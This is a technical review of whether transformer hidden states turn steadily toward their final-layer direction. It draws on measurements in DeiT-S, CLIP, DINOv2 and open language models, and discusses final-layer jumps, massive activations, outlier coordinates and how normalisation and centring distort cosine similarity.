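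Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a 12-layer image transformer with 384-dimensional hidden states, from scratch on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes). They used the centred states of the class token. This token starts as the same vector for every image, so centring turns that vector into zero, and the similarity is defined only from layer 1 onwards.

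They compared the cosine with CKA, whose value stays the same if all of a layer's vectors rotate together. For each layer, CKA starts from a square table, K, that holds the dot product of every pair of images' centred vectors. Two images have a large entry if their vectors are long and point in similar directions. CKA then compares the table for layer l with the table for layer L:

CKA = (sum over all entries of K(l) × K(L)) / (‖K(l)‖ ‖K(L)‖)

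Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. Suppose two images have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at a middle layer, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) at the last. The two layers' tables are identical, so CKA is 1, but the cosine similarity between each image's middle-layer and final-layer vectors is 0.

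Jiang and colleagues proposed that the two measures agree in DeiT-S because residual connections prevent such rotations. They tested this explanation on a simpler nine-layer network trained on handwritten digits. CKA rose in line with the accuracy of predictions made from each layer only when the network had residual connections.

The average similarity to the last layer rose with depth on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it reached a plateau, because the early layers changed the class token a great deal and the later layers changed it little. On ImageNet the class token kept changing throughout the network. The architecture was the same, so whether the rise is gradual depends partly on the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the CIFAR-10 model are redundant, which is plausible because ten classes of small images probably need less processing than a thousand classes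 of large ones.

Hidden states from widely separated layers were almost orthogonal on both datasets, although adjacent layers had high similarity for most images in the ImageNet model. Small turns between layers can add up to a large one. A vector that turns about 8° in the same plane at each of 11 steps ends at a right angle to its starting direction, even though the cosine similarity between adjacent steps is 0.99.

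Jiang and colleagues also drew box plots of how similarity to the last layer varies across images. A few images had negative values at layers far from the end. This is consistent with a monotone rise, because similarity could start below zero and then increase at every layer. But box plots don't track individual images from layer to layer, so they can't show how many images have at least one drop in similarity.

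### CLIP

Jiang and colleagues repeated the measurement on CLIP-B/32, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It has one 12-layer transformer for images and another for text. Each ends with a matrix that projects its output into a shared 512-dimensional space, where the model compares images with captions.

They applied each transformer's final projection to the hidden states of all its layers, then measured each layer's cosine similarity to the last layer. Similarity rose with depth in both the image and text transformers. It also rose when they compared each layer's image states with the final text state, and each layer's text states with the final image state. The cosine between the final image and text vectors was still well below 1, so this second rise does not mean that image and text vectors ever point the same way.

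The projection changes what is measured, because any part of the image transformer's 768-dimensional hidden states that it removes cannot affect the result. An early layer could add a large component in the removed dimensions, and a later layer could erase it, without any dip in the projected curve. The images came from CIFAR-10, and the text result rests on only ten different sentences, each consisting of "This is a photo of a" followed by a class name.

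Random weights should already produce some rise in similarity, and neither Lee nor Jiang and colleagues compared their models with an untrained one, so their curves don't show how much training adds. The models are also small and old by current standards. DeiT-S, for example, has 22 million parameters.

### Larger vision transformers trained without labels

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labelled images. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to measure similarity to the final layer in the largest DINOv2 model, which has about 1.1 billion parameters. Like Lee, they used raw vectors. They reported separate averages for three types of token: the class token, the patch tokens, which represent parts of the picture, and the registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of it.

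For registers, patch tokens and the class token, average similarity followed a smooth S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and levelling off near 1 before the end. The registers approached their final direction earliest, followed by the patch tokens. The class token turned sharply toward its final direction only in the last phase of the network. A single average over all tokens, like Lee's, would mostly reflect the patches, because a picture has hundreds of them and only one class token. It would largely hide the late turn of the class token, which represents the whole picture.

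These curves are better evidence of real convergence than Lee's. Jacobs and colleagues found that the states' lengths grew steadily with depth, and under the orthogonal baseline a state that still had to grow by 25% would have a similarity of only 0.8. If a state's similarity is near 1 while it is still growing, the later layers are mostly adding to its existing direction. Since the vectors are raw, though, some of the similarity could come from a component that all tokens share.

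Jacobs and colleagues interpret the final directions as attractors, meaning that the later layers pull a state towards them even after a disturbance. To test this, they added a small random vector at one layer and followed the disturbed state through the rest of the network. On average, it moved back towards the undisturbed path. Some of this return is automatic, because a disturbance of fixed size makes up a shrinking share of a growing vector. The class token was more sensitive to disturbances in the late layers, which fits its late change of direction.

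The same study compared hidden states at every pair of layers in many vision transformers. The layers formed a few consecutive blocks, with high similarity within each block and lower similarity between blocks. When the researchers divided the 12-layer version of DINOv2 into three blocks, the boundaries fell after layers 7 and 10. In the largest version, the speed at which tokens turned also changed abruptly at such boundaries. So even where similarity rises throughout, it may rise unevenly.

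Training choices affect this pattern. Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on the image dataset CIFAR-100 using stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training. The more often training skipped layers, the more similar the hidden states at different layers became. The researchers also trained small networks that reuse a few layers many times to reproduce the hidden states of larger ones. The small networks copied untrained vision transformers more accurately than trained ones, which suggests that some of the regularity across layers comes from the architecture. This is the closest these studies come to an untrained control, but it measures how accurately a small network can copy a larger one, not how similar each layer is to the final layer.

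*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Using correlations between whole layers, averaged over 5,000 images, it finds that DINOv2 changes more smoothly in its middle layers. The type of training appears to affect how gradual the change is, as the size of the dataset did in DeiT-S.

### Low similarity between early and late layers

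*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) introduces Bootleg, a self-supervised method that trains a vision transformer to predict the hidden states of several layers, including early ones, for masked parts of an image. The paper reports the correlation between each token's vectors at every pair of layers in two 12-layer models. This correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting from each vector the mean of its coordinates.

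Adjacent layers had average correlations of 0.81 in the smaller model and 0.84 in the larger one. Correlation fell quickly with distance and was close to zero between early and late layers. In the smaller model, layers 1 to 4 each had a correlation below 0.10 with layer 12. Correlation with layer 12 increased as layers came closer to it, which agrees with the monotone claim on average, but most of the increase came in the later layers.

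The study also found that CKA and a token-by-token measure can differ widely in size. Between the starting vectors and the final normalised output of the smaller model, CKA was 0.58 but the token-by-token correlation was only 0.05. The two measures still ranked pairs of layers in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, which supports the finding of Jiang and colleagues that the trends agree.

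The output of the final normalisation correlated only moderately with the late layers. A similarity curve that ends at the normalised vector could therefore include a sizeable last step that a curve ending at layer 12 would not.

A rise towards the final state also doesn't guarantee that the final state is the most useful. The Bootleg study classified images by comparing their vectors at each layer with those of labelled images. In four other self-supervised methods, accuracy peaked before the output. In the larger data2vec 2.0 model, it peaked at layer 7 of 12.

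Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, found something similar in a 24-layer CLIP image transformer. They mapped the cosine similarity between all pairs of layers and divided the network into layers 1 to 12, 13 to 20 and 21 to 24. Their map uses absolute values, so a cosine of −0.4 looks the same as one of 0.4, and a rising value could conceal a vector turning away from its final direction. They then trained language models to answer questions about pictures, each using the output of a single CLIP layer. Layer 23 gave higher scores than layer 24 on two tests of reading text in pictures, with 33.7 against 30.6 on TextVQA and 233 against 197 on OCRBench. For these tasks, the last step towards the final direction made the hidden states less useful.

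## Measurements in language models that generate text

A model that generates text predicts the next token at every position, so a hidden state that starts as the vector for one word has to end up pointing towards the words that could follow it. In the models in the previous section, the final state at a position mostly describes that same position. This is a reason to expect hidden states in text generators to change direction later and more sharply.

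Few researchers have published curves of similarity to the final layer for recent text generators. Most measure similarity between adjacent layers instead, to find layers that can be removed. Their measurement for the last two layers still gives one point on the curve.

### Comparing distant layers

In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh mapped the cosine similarity between every pair of layers in Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, and in Mistral-7B, with separate maps for the first token of a text and the token at position 50. The first token is a sink token, which receives a disproportionate share of the other tokens' attention although it often carries little meaning. It becomes one at layer 4 in Llama-2-13B and at layer 2 in Mistral-7B.

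For the token at position 50, similarity to the final layer rose with depth, as the monotone claim predicts. Its states were similar at neighbouring layers and less similar the further apart the layers were, and the state just after the sink layer had only a low similarity to the final state. Shin and colleagues describe this pattern as general for ordinary tokens, but these maps cover one position per model, and a dip of 0.01 or 0.02 can be too small to see on a map of this kind.

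The sink token's embedding changed little across layers. In Mistral-7B, its similarity was close to 1 between any two layers after layer 2. In Llama-2-13B, the later layers formed groups, with similarity close to 1 within a group and about 0.8 between groups. A curve of its similarity to the final layer would be almost flat in Mistral and would rise in steps in Llama. Shin and colleagues link this stability to a few very large coordinates that the residual connections carry forward. In a short prompt, such a token can noticeably raise the average similarity over all positions.

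They also compared the sink token with the ten tokens after it. The similarity between the sink and these tokens dropped sharply right after the sink layer and then tended to rise with depth, so ordinary tokens gradually turned towards the sink, whose direction barely changed. But a token can approach this shared direction without steadily approaching its own final state.

Shin and colleagues made their maps from each layer's input after normalisation. Every layer's normalisation has its own learned factors, which may cause some of the difference between layers. Raw states seem to behave roughly similarly. When the researchers used them to choose which tokens to process, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 9.64, somewhat worse than with normalised states (8.74, where lower is better) but still better than with randomly chosen tokens (10.83).

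The more important limit is that the maps compare the inputs of layers. Their last row is the state that enters the last layer, so the maps don't show how that layer changes a token's direction.

### The final-layer jump

The last layer often turns the hidden states much further than the middle layers do. Shibata and colleagues found this in all eight open models they tested. They measured the displacement, (1 − cosine)/2, that each layer causes, averaged over tokens in 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test of next-word prediction.

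To compare models, they defined a jump rate. If Ψ(k) is the displacement at layer k, the jump rate counted from layer l is

ζ(l) = 100 × the sum of max(0, Ψ(k) − Ψ(k−1)) over k = l, …, L

The formula adds up the increases in displacement from layer l to the end and ignores decreases. When l is the last layer, the jump rate is the increase in displacement from the second-to-last layer to the last. Each point of the jump rate then corresponds to a drop of 0.02 in adjacent-layer similarity.

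One example is a model with 30 layers and 3.4 billion parameters that Shibata and colleagues trained. The displacements at its last four layers were 0.0133, 0.0143, 0.0237 and 0.0758, which correspond to cosines of 0.973, 0.971, 0.953 and 0.848. Layer 27 rotated the states by about 13° and layer 30 by about 32°. The jump rate is 5.21 counted from the last layer and 6.25 counted from layer 28.

Layer 30 is the final layer, so the last of these cosines, between layers 29 and 30, also measures similarity to the final layer. It averaged 0.848 in this model.

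For the eight open models, the jump rates give an upper bound on the similarity one layer before the end. Displacement cannot be negative, and it grew towards the end in each model, so the last displacement must be at least as large as the total of the final run of increases. The similarity is therefore at most 1 − 2ζ/100, where ζ is the jump rate over the last three layers. For the 3.4-billion-parameter model, this bound is 0.875, close to the true value of 0.848.

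| Model | Jump rate, last layer only | Jump rate, last three layers | Highest possible similarity to the final layer at layer L−1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.6 | 22.7 | 0.55 |
| Llama, 70B | 10.1 | 16.2 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2B | 22.2 | 28.2 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 | 14.8 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 13.6 | 12.7 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 7.16 | 8.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.50 | 9.36 | 0.81 |
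| LayerSkip, 8B | 4.62 | 6.94 | 0.86 |

The two jump rates for DeepSeek-7B cannot both be right, because counting more layers cannot lower the rate. The model's ceiling is based on the smaller one.

Lee's averages at the same point were 0.90 for BERT and 0.88 for DistilBERT, both higher than every ceiling in the table. In Gemma-2B, the average state one layer before the end was still more than 60° from its final direction. LayerSkip, a Llama model trained to make predictions from every layer, also shows a jump, although a smaller one than most.

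The jump does not always come at the last layer. In Gemma-7B the largest increase came at the second-last layer, and Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had a milder jump at the third-last. Shibata and colleagues attribute this to unusual training. Gemma-7B's developers increased the share of high-quality data towards the end of training, and Phi-2 started from the weights of a smaller model. They did not test either explanation. The jump also appeared on Wikipedia text and school science questions, so the results did not depend on LAMBADA.

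Some of a measured jump may come from the final normalisation. Shibata and colleagues define h(L) as the state before this normalisation, but Hugging Face's code for Llama and Qwen2 models returns the last state after it.

Final normalisation cannot fully explain the jump, though, because in Gemma-7B and Phi-2 the jump starts before the last layer, where that normalisation has not yet been applied.

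### Abrupt but possibly monotone

A jump at the final layer is consistent with a monotonic rise, because the curve can never fall at its last step, but it does not show whether the similarity rose or fell in earlier layers.

The adjacent-layer averages for the 3.4-billion-parameter model don't determine whether similarity to the final layer rises at every step. The state of a token with exactly the average values would turn by 18° between layers 28 and 29 and by 32° between layers 29 and 30. At layer 28, it could therefore be anywhere from 14° to 50° from its final direction, a similarity between 0.97 and 0.65. Its similarity at layer 29 is 0.85, so it could have risen or fallen from layer 28.

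The jump undercuts the idea that the rise is gradual. Shibata and colleagues published the displacement at every layer of a smaller model, with 12 layers and 170 million parameters. If its updates were orthogonal to one another, each layer's similarity to the final layer would be the product of the later adjacent-layer similarities. That gives 0.09 at the start, 0.38 at layer 6, 0.74 at layer 11 and 1 at layer 12. The last step, 0.26, is nearly three times the next largest. The values up to layer 10 depend on the assumption, but the 0.74 is a direct measurement.

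In this model, the first layer also turned the states sharply, by about 61°, which was more than the last layer did. A 16-layer model with a billion parameters gave almost the same figure. Because the similarity starts so low, a large early turn may raise it only a little, whereas a large turn at the end always raises it a lot.

These results are also evidence against the straight, constant-speed paths that Jiang and colleagues assume. A state that moves along a straight line in equal steps turns by smaller angles as it gets longer, and Aubry and colleagues found that states get longer with depth in most trained language models. A sharp turn at the end therefore means that the state leaves the line or takes a much longer step along it.

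### How the jump grows during training

Lee's assumption applies to well-trained transformers, but training made the jump larger in the models Shibata and colleagues examined. The developers of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, publish copies saved during training, so the same model can be measured at several stages. Between 20% and 100% of training, the last layer's jump rate rose at every stage, from 1.03 to 11.2 in Pythia-1B, from 1.10 to 10.0 in Pythia-12B, from 6.06 to 11.9 in OLMo-1B and from 4.94 to 10.3 in OLMo-7B.

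Early in training, the similarity between the last two layers of Pythia-1B was 0.02 lower than between the preceding pair, and by the end it was 0.22 lower. The three models that Shibata and colleagues trained from scratch showed the same trend. In the largest, the jump rate rose from 1.62 a quarter of the way through training to 5.21 at the end, and further training on instructions and answers left it almost unchanged, at 5.14.

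They also trained two copies of the 170-million-parameter model on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 update steps and the other in 200,000. The jump rate was 1.93 in the first and 7.24 in the second. Fewer steps on the same data meant larger batches, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of step count from that of batch size. Other factors matter too, since OLMo-7B had a jump rate of 4.94 after about 110,000 steps, whereas Pythia-1B reached 11.2 after 143,000.

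Too little training does not explain the jump, because models trained for longer end more abruptly. "Well-trained" could mean something other than trained for longer, though, since Shibata and colleagues removed the jump by adding a penalty to the training loss, and the resulting models scored slightly better on average. The jump seems to come from the standard way of training language models and is not needed for good performance.

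### The rest of the curve

Two other studies give indirect evidence about the layers before the jump. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks with the model's final output. Before the last layer, both outputs had a positive cosine with the final output, so each moved the state at least partly in its final direction. The feed-forward outputs were usually larger and better aligned than the attention outputs. In the last layer, the attention output had a negative cosine.

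A rising curve would usually require positive cosines, but they do not guarantee one, because a block can add even more in other directions. The same study found that correlation between layers decays with distance, and more slowly among the middle layers. The layers before the tenth and the last five differed from the rest, which fits a curve that changes most at its two ends.

The more direct evidence concerns T5, a family of Google models that read a text and then generate another, such as a summary. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that stopped each token at the earliest layer whose prediction matched the final layer's, then measured the cosine similarity between the token's states at those two layers. This similarity decreased significantly as the models got larger and the outputs longer. The result compares models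 and tasks, so it does not show that similarity falls from one layer to the next. It does show that a token's prediction can match the final layer's well before its state reaches its final direction.

The remaining difference in direction reduced output quality. When a token stopped early, the method copied its state to the later layers, where other tokens attend to it. On SAMSum, a dataset of conversations to summarise, this lowered the quality score by 0.67 points in the smallest T5 model tested and by 1.24 in a larger one. On two datasets with long outputs, the score fell by 7.99 and 4.69 points. Every stopped token had the right prediction, so the drop in quality most likely came from what the copied states passed on to other tokens.

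None of these studies reports a layer at which average similarity to the final layer falls. This is only weak evidence that similarity rises monotonically, because there are few measurements and none follows many individual tokens from layer to layer.

### Neighbouring layers that look almost the same

Similarity between adjacent layers is much better documented, and it is very high in the late middle layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* measured it at the last token of logic and mathematics questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The similarity exceeded 95% in the layers shortly before the final stage, which in one case were layers 23 to 28. The researchers call these layers idle, reasoning that a layer whose output is so close to its input adds little new information.

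A layer with a cosine of 0.95 turns the state by only 18°, which makes it a sensible candidate for removal. Shibata and colleagues cite earlier work in which engineers could often delete such layers without reducing a model's performance. But the layer's update is not necessarily tiny, since an update at right angles to the state and a third as long also gives a cosine of 0.95.

High similarity can also result from the state vector growing in length. In the orthogonal baseline with equal updates and a short starting vector, adjacent-layer similarity exceeds 0.95 at every step after layer 10. Yet every layer adds an equally large vector in an entirely new direction, so none is idle in the sense the researchers intend.

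A run of layers that each turn the state only slightly does not mean that the state has settled near its final direction, because small turns can add up. An 18° turn gives a cosine similarity of 0.95, so after six unrelated turns of that size, the similarity between the start and end of the run is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports cosine similarities often close to 1 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B, and attributes them to anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in a few shared directions. If the shared component is perpendicular to the rest of the state and five times as long, a layer can replace the rest with a vector of the same length perpendicular to both, and the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is still 25/26, or about 0.96.

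## Outlier coordinates, special tokens and normalisation

Part of the high similarity between layers comes from directions that many hidden states share. In the extreme case, the shared direction is a single coordinate, which then determines almost all of the cosine.

### How one coordinate can fix a cosine

Take two vectors of 1,000 coordinates. The first coordinate is 100 in both, and the other 999 are unrelated random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

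- The first coordinate adds 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the dot product. The others add about 0, give or take 32.
- Each vector has a squared length of about 10,000 + 999 = 10,999.
- The cosine is about 10,000/10,999, or 0.91.

Without the first coordinate, the cosine would be about 0. When it is included, the other 999 coordinates (99.9% of the total) can only move the cosine between 0.82, if their values in one vector are the exact negatives of those in the other, and 1, if they are identical.

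If two vectors share a component of length m, and their remaining parts each have length r and are orthogonal, their cosine is m²/(m² + r²). Residual connections make a shared component likely between layers because they carry large values forward.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that many open models have "massive" activations, which they define as values whose size exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In Llama-2-7B, the hidden states of a short text at one middle layer had about 40,000 values with a median size of 0.2. At most four were massive, and the largest was above 2,000.

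The massive values always appeared in the same two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. In Llama-2-13B they appeared only on the first token. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B they also appeared on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones. They call the affected tokens spike tokens. In those blocks the output in a spike coordinate is roughly λ(s · h)², where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large constant, so only tokens that line up with s produce a spike. The first token does so reliably because it can attend only to itself, which means attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In each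 of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items became spike tokens when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's input, which is the same for every text in a given model.

The spike then stays almost constant until blocks near the end add values of about the same size and the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list the blocks responsible. Each layer has two blocks, so their list converts to layers as follows.

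| Model | Number of layers | Layers that write the spike | Layers that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The last layer also cancels the spike in Llama-3-8B. This is a very large instance of the write-and-erase detour that the training loss permits. However, *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports a pre-norm model in which the largest values kept rising up to the output.

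The model depends on the spikes, but they contain no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four spikes in Llama-2-7B to zero at layer 2, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they replaced the spikes with their averages over 100 texts, it stayed at 5.47. The spikes act like constants, so any similarity between layers that comes from them is not evidence that the model is refining its answer.

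### The similarity curve of a spike token

The shape of a spike token's curve depends on how completely the last layers cancel the spike. Suppose the spike has length 3,000 in the middle layers, and the rest of the state has length 30 there and 60 at the last layer. Suppose also that, with the spike coordinates excluded, the state's cosine with the final state is 0.2 just before the spike appears and 0.5 in the middle layers.

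| Share of the spike left at the last layer | Similarity just before the spike | Similarity in the middle layers | Similarity at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1 |
| All | 0.004 | 1.00 | 1 |

If the last layers cancel the spike completely, the similarity collapses when the spike appears, stays near zero for most of the network and jumps at the end. If they leave even 1% of the spike, the similarity rises when the spike appears. In this example, the change from falling to rising happens when about 0.4% of the spike remains. A spike that survives produces a sharp early rise followed by a flat line near 1, and neither the rise nor the flat line reflects the token's content.

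Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the spike coordinates return to a normal range by the end of the network, which puts their models near the top of the table. If so, the first token of almost any text is likely to violate Assumption 1, which covers every token, unless that first token's similarity was already close to zero before the spike. This prediction is based on the sizes of the coordinates, and nobody seems to have checked it by plotting similarity at every layer.

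The available measurements cover parts of this pattern. *OrthoRank* reports nearly constant sink-token states, which correspond to the flat middle stretch, but its measurements stop at the state entering the last layer, before much of the cancelling happens. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that different spike tokens had varied directions before the spike, but their cosine similarity to each other approached 1 afterwards. A spike token's direction then no longer identifies the token.

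Registers in vision transformers are a similar kind of token, and their cosine similarity to the final layer has been measured across the full depth of the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that registers also act as constants, independent of the image. This fits Jacobs and colleagues' finding that registers in DINOv2 reach their final direction before other tokens do.

Averaging over tokens hides nearly all of this. In a text of 100 tokens, a drop of 0.2 in one token's similarity lowers the mean by 0.002. Cancelled spikes also contribute little to the final-layer jump. One token that turns by 90° at the last layer adds 0.005 to the average displacement over 100 tokens, about a tenth of the increase that Shibata and colleagues measured in their 3.4-billion-parameter model. The effect would be larger in short prompts and in models where many tokens spike.

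Design and training choices greatly affect the size of the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch. The standard pre-norm version had a largest value of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest value to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, to 9.8. Training the standard version on twice as much text halved the spike, while training it without weight decay tripled it.

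A model can therefore perform well without large spikes, although one that has learned to use them fails when they are removed. But the spikes are hard to eliminate by other means. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a residual stream split into a working part and a protected part from which the model makes its prediction. In models of 160 and 290 million parameters with this design, the spike reappeared on the first token in the protected part.

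### Coordinates that are large for most tokens

Spikes affect a few tokens, but some other coordinates are large for most tokens and can distort an average over a whole text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, and none of them was a spike coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, had already shown that a few coordinates can dominate the cosine in older models. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and split each pair's cosine into contributions from the 768 coordinates. In XLNet, one coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine at layers 10 and 11. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates each supplied about 27%.

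They also removed the dominant coordinates and checked whether the same pairs still looked similar. Almost nothing changed in the early layers, but at layer 11 of BERT, the cosine computed without one coordinate explained only 5% of the variation in the original cosine.

This matters for Lee's BERT curve, which uses raw vectors. At layer 11, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, and one coordinate contributed 88% of that, or about 0.45. If that coordinate has a similar value in every token and takes up the same share of the state at layer 12, it accounts for about half of the 0.90 that Lee measured between the two layers. Its actual contribution is probably a little smaller, because random tokens were less alike at layer 12. The early layers have no such dominant coordinate, so its growth could also explain part of the rise in Lee's curve. Nobody has recomputed the curve without that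 coordinate.

A coordinate's weight in the cosine is a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

They tested four corrections:

- standardising, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation
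- subtracting the mean only
- subtracting the mean and removing the seven directions of greatest variation
- replacing values by their ranks within the vector

They judged each correction by how well the resulting cosine between words agreed with people's ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best and improved agreement in nearly every layer. With the raw cosine, agreement had seemed to decline in the last layers, but standardising removed most of that decline. An apparent change late in a network can thus come from a few coordinates while the rest of the vector keeps its information.

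Standardising is less straightforward when comparing layers, because dividing each layer by its own standard deviations can hide a real change in direction. Suppose a token has the state (1, 1) at a middle layer and (10, 1) at the last, and the standard deviations are (1, 1) and (10, 1). The raw cosine is 0.77, but dividing each state by its own layer's standard deviations makes both (1, 1) and raises the cosine to 1. Dividing both by the last layer's standard deviations gives (0.1, 1) and (1, 1), and the cosine is 0.77 again. Similarly, Tsatsos compares a base model with its successors by dividing both models' states by the base model's standard deviations, so that they share one coordinate system.

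Choosing which coordinates to remove by ranking them only at the last layer would miss a spike that the last layer has just cancelled. It is safer to find the dominant coordinates at every layer and remove the whole set from all layers.

### The final normalisation

Rescaling a whole vector doesn't change its cosine similarity with other vectors, so the final normalisation affects the similarity only through the mean subtraction and the learned per-coordinate factors and offsets. Llama models use RMSNorm, which keeps the learned factors but omits the mean subtraction and offsets.

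The factors can change a vector's direction. With factors of 2 and 0.5, the state (3, 4) becomes a multiple of (6, 2), and the cosine between the two is 0.82. Even if the last layer left this state unchanged, the cosine with the normalised state at layer L would jump from 0.82 for the raw state at layer L−1 to 1 at layer L.

Subtracting the mean can also change a vector's direction. For example, (4, 1, 1) has a mean of 2 and becomes (2, −1, −1), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.58. With thousands of coordinates the mean is usually close to zero, so the learned factors and offsets probably matter more.

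Software can introduce this jump without any warning in the output. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* documentation page cautions that the last entry in the list of hidden states does not always match the model's separately returned final state, because some models normalise the last hidden state when they return it. The page doesn't list these models, so a researcher has to check each model's code, as Tsatsos did for Llama and Qwen2. The decoder code in PaddleNLP, a language-model library built on Baidu's PaddlePaddle, overwrites the last entry with the normalised state.

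Normalisation at the last layer can have a large effect. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* omits the last layer from most of its plots because a normalisation applied only there "drastically altered" the states.

Using raw states throughout or applying the final normalisation to every layer avoids the mismatch. Using raw states may mean reading the last layer's output directly instead of taking it from the library's list. Normalising every layer puts the states in the form the unembedding takes as input and reduces the influence of coordinates with small learned factors. The two methods can produce different curves, and a rise that appears in only one of them is weak evidence that similarity rises monotonically with depth.

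### What centring removes

In the example with 1,000 coordinates, centring removes the shared value of 100 and lowers the cosine from 0.91 to about 0. A centred curve therefore shows whether a token's difference from the average approaches its final direction.

Centring does not help with a coordinate that varies widely between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean improved most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still determined the cosine.

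Subtracting the mean can also spread a spike to tokens without one. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's two massive values average about 2,557 and −1,507, so in a 100-token text that token alone shifts the mean by about 26 in one coordinate and −15 in the other. Subtracting this mean adds an offset of length about 30 to every other token. An ordinary state has a length of about 19, if its values are roughly normally distributed around zero with a median size of 0.2.

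The offset lasts as long as the spike does. If the last layers cancel the spike completely, the final states have no offset, and every ordinary token's similarity to the final layer drops to about 54% of its proper value throughout the middle layers, then recovers when the spike disappears. The centred curve would then show a late jump caused by the centring.

Averaging separately for each position avoids this, as does leaving out the spike tokens. Jiang and colleagues also avoid it by centring class tokens using only other class tokens. But separate averages fail for a start-of-text symbol that opens every prompt. The symbol attends only to itself, so its state is the same in every text, and centring gives the zero vector, for which the cosine is undefined.

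### What a fair test must report

Zhong and colleagues come closer than most to a full report. They give the cosine for separate groups of tokens and for every pair of layers, with the relative size of each update and a centred CKA alongside. Their figures are still averages, however, and the monotone claim concerns individual tokens. A test of it would have to report:

- whether the final state comes before or after the final normalisation, and whether the other layers had the same treatment
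- whether the vectors are raw, centred or standardised, and which tokens and layers supplied the means and standard deviations
- the curves for first tokens, punctuation and ordinary tokens separately, with the length of the texts
- the curve with the dominant coordinates removed, and the rule for choosing them
- the ratio of each state's length to the final length, or the curve of an untrained copy, as a baseline
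- the share of tokens whose similarity falls at one or more layers before the last, and the size of the falls, using a threshold chosen in advance

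## What intermediate layers predict and encode

If each layer refines the model's answer, the predictions of successive layers should move towards the final prediction. Cosine similarity to the final layer is a poor guide to whether they do. Suppose a model without a final normalisation chooses between "yes", with unembedding vector (0, 1), and "no", with (0, −1). The final state is (8, 1), so the model predicts "yes". An earlier state of (8, −1) has a similarity of 0.97 with the final state but predicts "no", while an earlier state of (0, 1) predicts "yes" with a similarity of 0.12.

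An intermediate state can point in almost the same direction as the final state and still predict a different word. The model scores word a higher than word b when the dot product of its state with w(a) − w(b) is positive, where w(a) is the unembedding vector of a. If the final state has a positive cosine m with w(a) − w(b), an earlier state is guaranteed to score a higher only if its cosine similarity to the final state is above √(1 − m²). This threshold is 0.95 when m is 0.3 and 0.995 when m is 0.1.

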